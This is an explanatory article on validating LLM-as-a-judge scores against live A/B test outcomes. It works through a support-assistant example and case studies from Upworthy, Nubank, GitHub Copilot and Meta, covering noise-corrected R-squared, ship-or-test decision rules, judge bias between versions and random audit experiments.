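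Anchors also go out of date when the human standard changes. If the shop extends its return window for electronics from 14 days to 30 and updates the judge's prompt, the judge will correctly disagree with human grades based on the old policy. Li's monitor would report this as a change in the judge. The shop should regrade the affected anchors whenever a policy or criterion changes and then calculate a new baseline.

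New human labels address several of these problems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new outputs each week. The sample covers outputs the judge accepted, sent back for revision and rejected, with extra weight on newer products. At least three people grade each output, and the system compares how often the judge agrees with the majority to how often each person does. If the judge has drifted, the team revises the judge's instructions, reviews the changes by hand before release and keeps the old version so it can revert.

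The shop could use a smaller version of this to refresh its anchors, replacing perhaps 50 of the 200 each month with newly labeled live replies. Before it computes a new baseline, it should check the judge on the old anchors. Otherwise, if the judge had become harsher the week before, the new baseline would include that change and the monitor would never report it.

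## Whether better offline scores predict better results for users

A change can raise an accurate judge's scores and still make the assistant less useful. Suppose the shop's judge agrees with people on nearly every reply and scores the anchors the same way each month. The team rewrites the assistant's prompt so that every reply quotes the full returns policy. The share of test replies that give the right return window rises from 90% to 93%, and human labelers confirm the gain. But customers now have to read six sentences of policy before they reach the link for printing a return label, and more of them give up and write again.

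Cases like this are the main reason to choose between versions based on user outcomes. A customer's outcome can depend on aspects of the reply that the author of a criterion didn't think of. The shop can measure outcomes with an A/B test, which randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one. It could compare the share of customers in each group who solved their problem without writing again within seven days.

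*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* calls close agreement between LLM judges and people necessary, but not sufficient, for Netflix's AI-written explanations of its recommendations to benefit users. Netflix therefore ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Showing the explanations led to 0.3% more sessions in which members found something to play, and 0.2% more viewing of shows they hadn't seen before, than showing none.

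Few companies can run a test that large for every change. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, would let a team skip the A/B test only if offline gains had predicted gains for users in comparable past changes.

### Four kinds of validity

Schultzberg separates four claims that a team might make about a scorer.

| Level | What it means for the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge and people agree on individual replies | Human labels |
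| Cross-system | The judge ranks very different models as people do | Benchmark scores and people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one A/B test, the new version affects a customer's outcome only through the score of the reply | Scores and outcomes for the same customers |
| Trial | Changes that raise the score more also help customers more | Offline and live results for many past changes |

Most tests of scorers cover the first two levels. Unit-level validity is hard to check with a test set because no customer received the test replies. A team deciding whether to release a product change needs trial-level validity, because it has to predict the change's effect.

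The distinction comes from medical trials. Patients with a better result on a blood test may live longer, but a drug that improves the result doesn't necessarily extend anyone's life. Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level validity can each hold without the other. For example, one change might raise the shop's score by adding missing deadlines, which helps customers. Another might raise it just as much by adding policy text that confuses them. Even if each change affects customers only through what the judge scores, you can't tell from the size of the gain which change helps them.

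### How noise turns 0.6 into 0.24

To measure trial-level validity, a team lists the offline and live effects of each past change, fits a straight line that predicts the live effects from the offline ones, and calculates R-squared. R-squared is the share of the variation in live effects that the line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The team sees only estimates of both effects, because the test set and the A/B test are finite. Schultzberg's example is a support assistant whose true R-squared is 0.6. Across past changes, the true offline effects have a variance of 4, and measurement noise adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. The true live effects have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09, so only 50% is real. The R-squared that the team observes is therefore:

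0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful scorer. It can correct for the noise by subtracting the known noise variance from the observed variances before calculating R-squared. Schultzberg tested this on simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5, where each measure had as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected R-squared averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53, though the corrected figure for a single log was still typically off by about 0.17.

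The correction can fail if the log contains only changes that passed an offline check. The remaining offline effects may then vary less than the noise the team subtracts. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true R-squared of 0.6 look like 1.

### Ship, test or kill

From the corrected figures, the team can predict the live effect of a new change:

predicted live effect = average live effect + b × (offline change − average offline change)

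The slope b is the covariance of the true offline and live effects, divided by the observed variance of the offline effects. In the example it is 0.465 ÷ 5, or about 0.093, so each extra point offline predicts a live gain of less than a tenth of a point. On average, past changes raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of resolved problems by 0.05 points. The true live effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

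Suppose the team accepts a 10% risk of error. It ships a change that has at least a 90% chance of helping, drops one that has at most a 10% chance, and runs an A/B test on anything in between. The table applies this rule to four changes.

| Offline change | Predicted live change | Chance that it doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
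| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact cut-offs are +2.94 and −3.02 points. The team would ship 14% of changes and reject 6% on scores alone, and run A/B tests on the other 80%. Without a test, it would ship fewer than 3% if R-squared were 0.3 and 27% if it were 0.9.

These figures assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution and that the new change resembles the past ones. When Schultzberg simulated a log in which a fifth of changes belonged to a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome, 26% of the shipped changes didn't help, above the intended maximum of 10%. The error rate is also more likely to exceed its target when the log is short. With a 5% target, it did so for 20% of simulated logs of 100 changes and 6% of those with 400.

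### A judge that is less accurate on the new version

The errors in the offline score discussed so far are random, and a larger test set would reduce them. A judge can also make different mistakes on the two versions. For example, its sensitivity, the share of good replies it marks as good, might be three percentage points lower for the new version, perhaps because that version's good replies are worded in an unfamiliar way.

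| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Good replies passed, as a share of all replies | 56.70% | 56.55% |
| Bad replies passed, as a share of all replies | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is 2 points better, but its pass rate is 0.25 points lower because the judge's sensitivity fell. If sensitivity had stayed at 90%, the pass rate would have risen by 1.7 points, which understates the gain but has the right sign. The drop in sensitivity subtracts 3 × 0.65, or 1.95 points, from that rise. More test cases would not remove this error and would only make the team more confident that the new version is worse.

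A shared judge makes the same error when it scores live replies. If the shop runs this judge on its test set and then on both halves of an A/B test, it may see a small loss each time. The team could easily mistake the second result for independent confirmation of the first, although both come from the same error. The study of coding agents described earlier found a real case of such uneven judging.

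Human labels on replies from both versions can correct the error, but the team would need roughly 870 good replies from each version to have about a 50% chance of detecting a three-point difference in the judge's sensitivity. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to three points between versions, the observed loss of 0.25 points is consistent with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. An A/B test that counts solved problems avoids this error because it doesn't use the judge to measure the outcome.

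Schultzberg also warns against calculating the score and the outcome from the same conversations. A batch of unusually easy questions would raise both, so their errors would be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 appears as 0.98, and the share of shipped changes that don't help rises above the 10% limit. A team that scores the live conversations in its A/B tests shouldn't use those scores to show that its offline scorer predicts outcomes.

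### Four comparisons of scores with live results

Schultzberg applied the method to the public archive of Upworthy, a US media site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The analysis excluded tests with faulty randomization or too few views, which left 183 headline changes, one from each test. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The live outcome was clicks.

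Customer support is closer to the shop's case. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe agents at the bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. For an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, they compared the failure rate on offline evaluators with customers' ratings. The rating was a transactional net promoter score, for which customers say immediately after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the service.

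Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with results from 20 completed A/B experiments for a tool that suggests edits while developers write code. The results include how many suggestions developers accepted or dismissed and how much suggested code they kept.

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user of a chat assistant would start another session within six hours. They averaged its predictions over 4,832 fixed test cases. They used earlier experiments to convert the difference between two versions' averages into a predicted effect on engagement over seven days. They then tested this conversion, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

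| | What the offline score measured | Live outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy | Clarity of the headline | Clicks | R-squared of 0.023 across 183 changes |
| Nubank | Failures on the agent's own criteria | Customer rating | "Strong positive correlation" across 11 versions of one agent, with no coefficient in the text |
| GitHub Copilot | Quality and type of code suggestions | Suggestions accepted or dismissed, and code kept | No displayed association passed the corrected significance threshold, with 8–10 experiments in nearly every correlation |
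| Meta | Predicted return within six hours, adjusted using past experiments | Engagement over seven days | 58 of 75 predicted rises or falls confirmed, and none in the wrong direction |

For Meta's other 17 predictions, the live result was too uncertain to show a direction. Li and colleagues calculated every prediction before its experiment ran, but they decided how to analyze the results after the experiments had run.

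### Why the results differ

The Upworthy judge gave high ratings to headlines that didn't withhold the point, although withholding it can be a good way to get clicks. The measurement was precise, since an estimated 93% of the observed variance in score changes was real. Under Schultzberg's rule, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the A/B test, so none would have. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. Nubank's criteria, which included whether the agent checked the delivery data and resolved the whole problem, were closer to what its customers wanted.

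A score may also predict one outcome and not another. In Copilot's two phases of development, models with higher totals on a benchmark of editing scenarios had more dismissed suggestions (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60), but the correlations with accepted suggestions were 0.25 and 0.05. Microsoft thinks the benchmark may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions. Another benchmark used a judge that saw whether developers had accepted or rejected earlier suggestions. Models with better scores on it had fewer dismissed suggestions in both phases (correlations of −0.71 and −0.45), but the scores had no consistent relationship with how much code developers kept.

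Nubank also made a much wider range of changes. The first version of its agent could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards, and the best raised the customer rating by 37 percentage points. The two versions with the largest offline gains reduced failures by about 20 to 25 points and had the highest ratings, while one with almost no offline gain had almost no live gain. A scorer can easily detect differences that large. But because each version built on earlier ones, both measures would tend to improve over time, so these 11 versions are weaker evidence than 11 unrelated changes.

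Copilot's candidates were more alike, partly because the team screened most of them offline first. Microsoft also left out four experiments that it had stopped early, mostly because the models were clearly doing worse. Removing the worst candidates makes any real relationship harder to see. (Nubank also used its evaluators to exclude weak versions, but the remaining ones still differed greatly.)

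The Copilot results also come from only 20 experiments, split into two phases, which is too few to tell whether the benchmarks predict results for users. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in either direction to pass a single test at the 5% level, and Microsoft used a stricter threshold because it tested many pairs. For the correlation of −0.71, the uncertainty interval ran from about −0.95 to −0.09.

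Mixing different kinds of change can hide a relationship, reverse it or create a false one. When Meta compared models from different capability tiers, 31 of 32 predictions from the classifier's unadjusted score were in the wrong direction. None were after the score was adjusted for the difference in tier. The adjustment made little difference between models in the same tier, where 25 of 42 predictions were confirmed with it and 23 of 40 without it. Schultzberg gives an example of a false relationship, in which two groups of changes each have an R-squared of zero but a combined R-squared of 0.81. This could happen at the shop if model upgrades raised both scores and outcomes while prompt edits did little to either. The combined data would then make the scorer look useful for choosing between prompts when it wasn't.

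Nubank's debt-management agent reduced evaluator failures by only 3.5 points, but its customer rating rose by 40. The company's credit-limit agent reduced failures on two criteria by about 15 and 11 points, and its rating rose by 4.5. The agents had different criteria and customers, so a gain on one agent's evaluators can't predict the size of the live gain for another.

A benchmark scores a model's output, but users' experience also depends on how the product displays it. Microsoft tested the same Copilot model with and without changes to how the editor displayed its suggestions. Compared with the previous system, dismissals rose by 12% without those changes and fell by 10% with them. A score for the model alone could not have predicted both results, though neither was statistically strong after allowing for the 12 metrics tested.

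Li and colleagues give the best evidence that an offline score can be useful, but their score had been fitted to past live results. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, a version of it had an F1 score of 72%, against 47% for the best of five other evaluators, including model-based judges, that Meta teams were using. Still, Meta uses the score only to choose which versions to A/B test. The shop also couldn't use Meta's target of users returning within six hours, because a customer who comes back to support that soon probably still has a problem.

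### What live outcomes miss

A live test can be slow even for a simple outcome. Suppose the assistant solves 70% of problems, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement. The shop would need about 33,000 conversations with each version. At 1,000 conversations a day, that would take more than two months, plus a week to see which customers write again. Offline scoring takes minutes, so the shop can use it to reject most bad ideas before any customer sees them.

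A wrong answer can also score well on the outcome measure. The customer who asked about headphones after 20 days was pleased to hear that there were ten days left. If they don't write again within seven days, the A/B test counts the problem as solved. They discover the mistake only when the warehouse refuses the return. A version that correctly told them it was too late might get a complaint the same afternoon and look worse in the test. In Nubank's results, ratings rose as failures fell, which suggests that customers usually prefer better answers, but this may not hold when the correct answer is unwelcome.

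Teams can improve an outcome measure without improving the assistant. For example, Gupta and colleagues point out that an assistant can get higher satisfaction scores by handing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human agents and keeping the easy cases. Nubank therefore also tracks the share of customers who solve their problem without a human agent.

Rare harm is even harder to detect. Suppose a new version raised the rate of dangerous replies from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. If the 33,000 customers with each version got one reply each, the old version would give about three dangerous replies and the new one about seven. That difference could easily be chance, and most of the customers who got those replies might still count as satisfied. The shop still needs its safety scorers and provoked failures to find such replies.

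Offline benchmarks and live experiments can both miss the same failure. During Copilot's development, staff who used the tool noticed that it sometimes put the right code a line or more away from where it belonged, which neither kind of measurement had captured. Microsoft added a set of 19 cases, drawn from failures found in internal testing, to screen later models. Scores on this set had little association with live results, which is acceptable because the set is meant to stop known mistakes from coming back.

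The shop can therefore require a live gain for most releases without approving a release on that basis alone. If a new version solves a larger share of problems but states the wrong return window more often, the shop should fix those errors first.

### Random audits after scores start deciding

A team that ships some changes on offline scores alone stops learning whether those scores still predict outcomes. Under the rule in Schultzberg's example, the team A/B tests only changes with offline effects between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It has no live results for the changes it ships without testing, and a mistake in one of those would reach every customer.

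The relationship may break down in that range first. Suppose the shop's developers learn that the judge passes more replies if the replies list every returns rule. The developers keep adding rules, and the score keeps rising, but the replies become harder to use. Small gains in the score might still help customers while large ones no longer do, so A/B tests of changes with small gains would not reveal the problem.

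Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. These audit experiments needn't delay a release, since the team can ship the new version and keep a small group of customers on the old one. The selection has to be random because if developers audit only the changes they doubt, the results won't represent the rest. In the example, audited changes should improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a clearly lower figure would mean that the rule no longer works. The team can also audit some of the changes it would have rejected, though this exposes customers to versions that are probably worse.

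Schultzberg simulated a product with 150 proposed changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true offline gains beyond two points reduced the expected benefit to users. Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes per period on scores alone. About six of them didn't help, an error rate of 31% against a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs, while auditing 40% of the shipped changes revealed it in 96%, typically after three or four periods.

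When the audits raised an alarm, the simulated team returned to testing every change live. After the breakdown, this reduced the number of shipped changes that didn't help from 59 to 23 per run. Updating the prediction with the audit results instead reduced it to 31.

A 40% audit rate takes a lot of work, and Schultzberg does not settle which rate is best. It also gives a small team little information. If the shop makes 40 changes a year and ships 14% of them on scores alone, it will ship five or six that way and audit about two. It would need five years to log 200 changes, and by then its assistant and judge would probably have changed too much for the early entries to be comparable. A shop of that size has little to gain from letting scores approve releases, but it can use them to reject bad versions and choose which of the others to test on customers.
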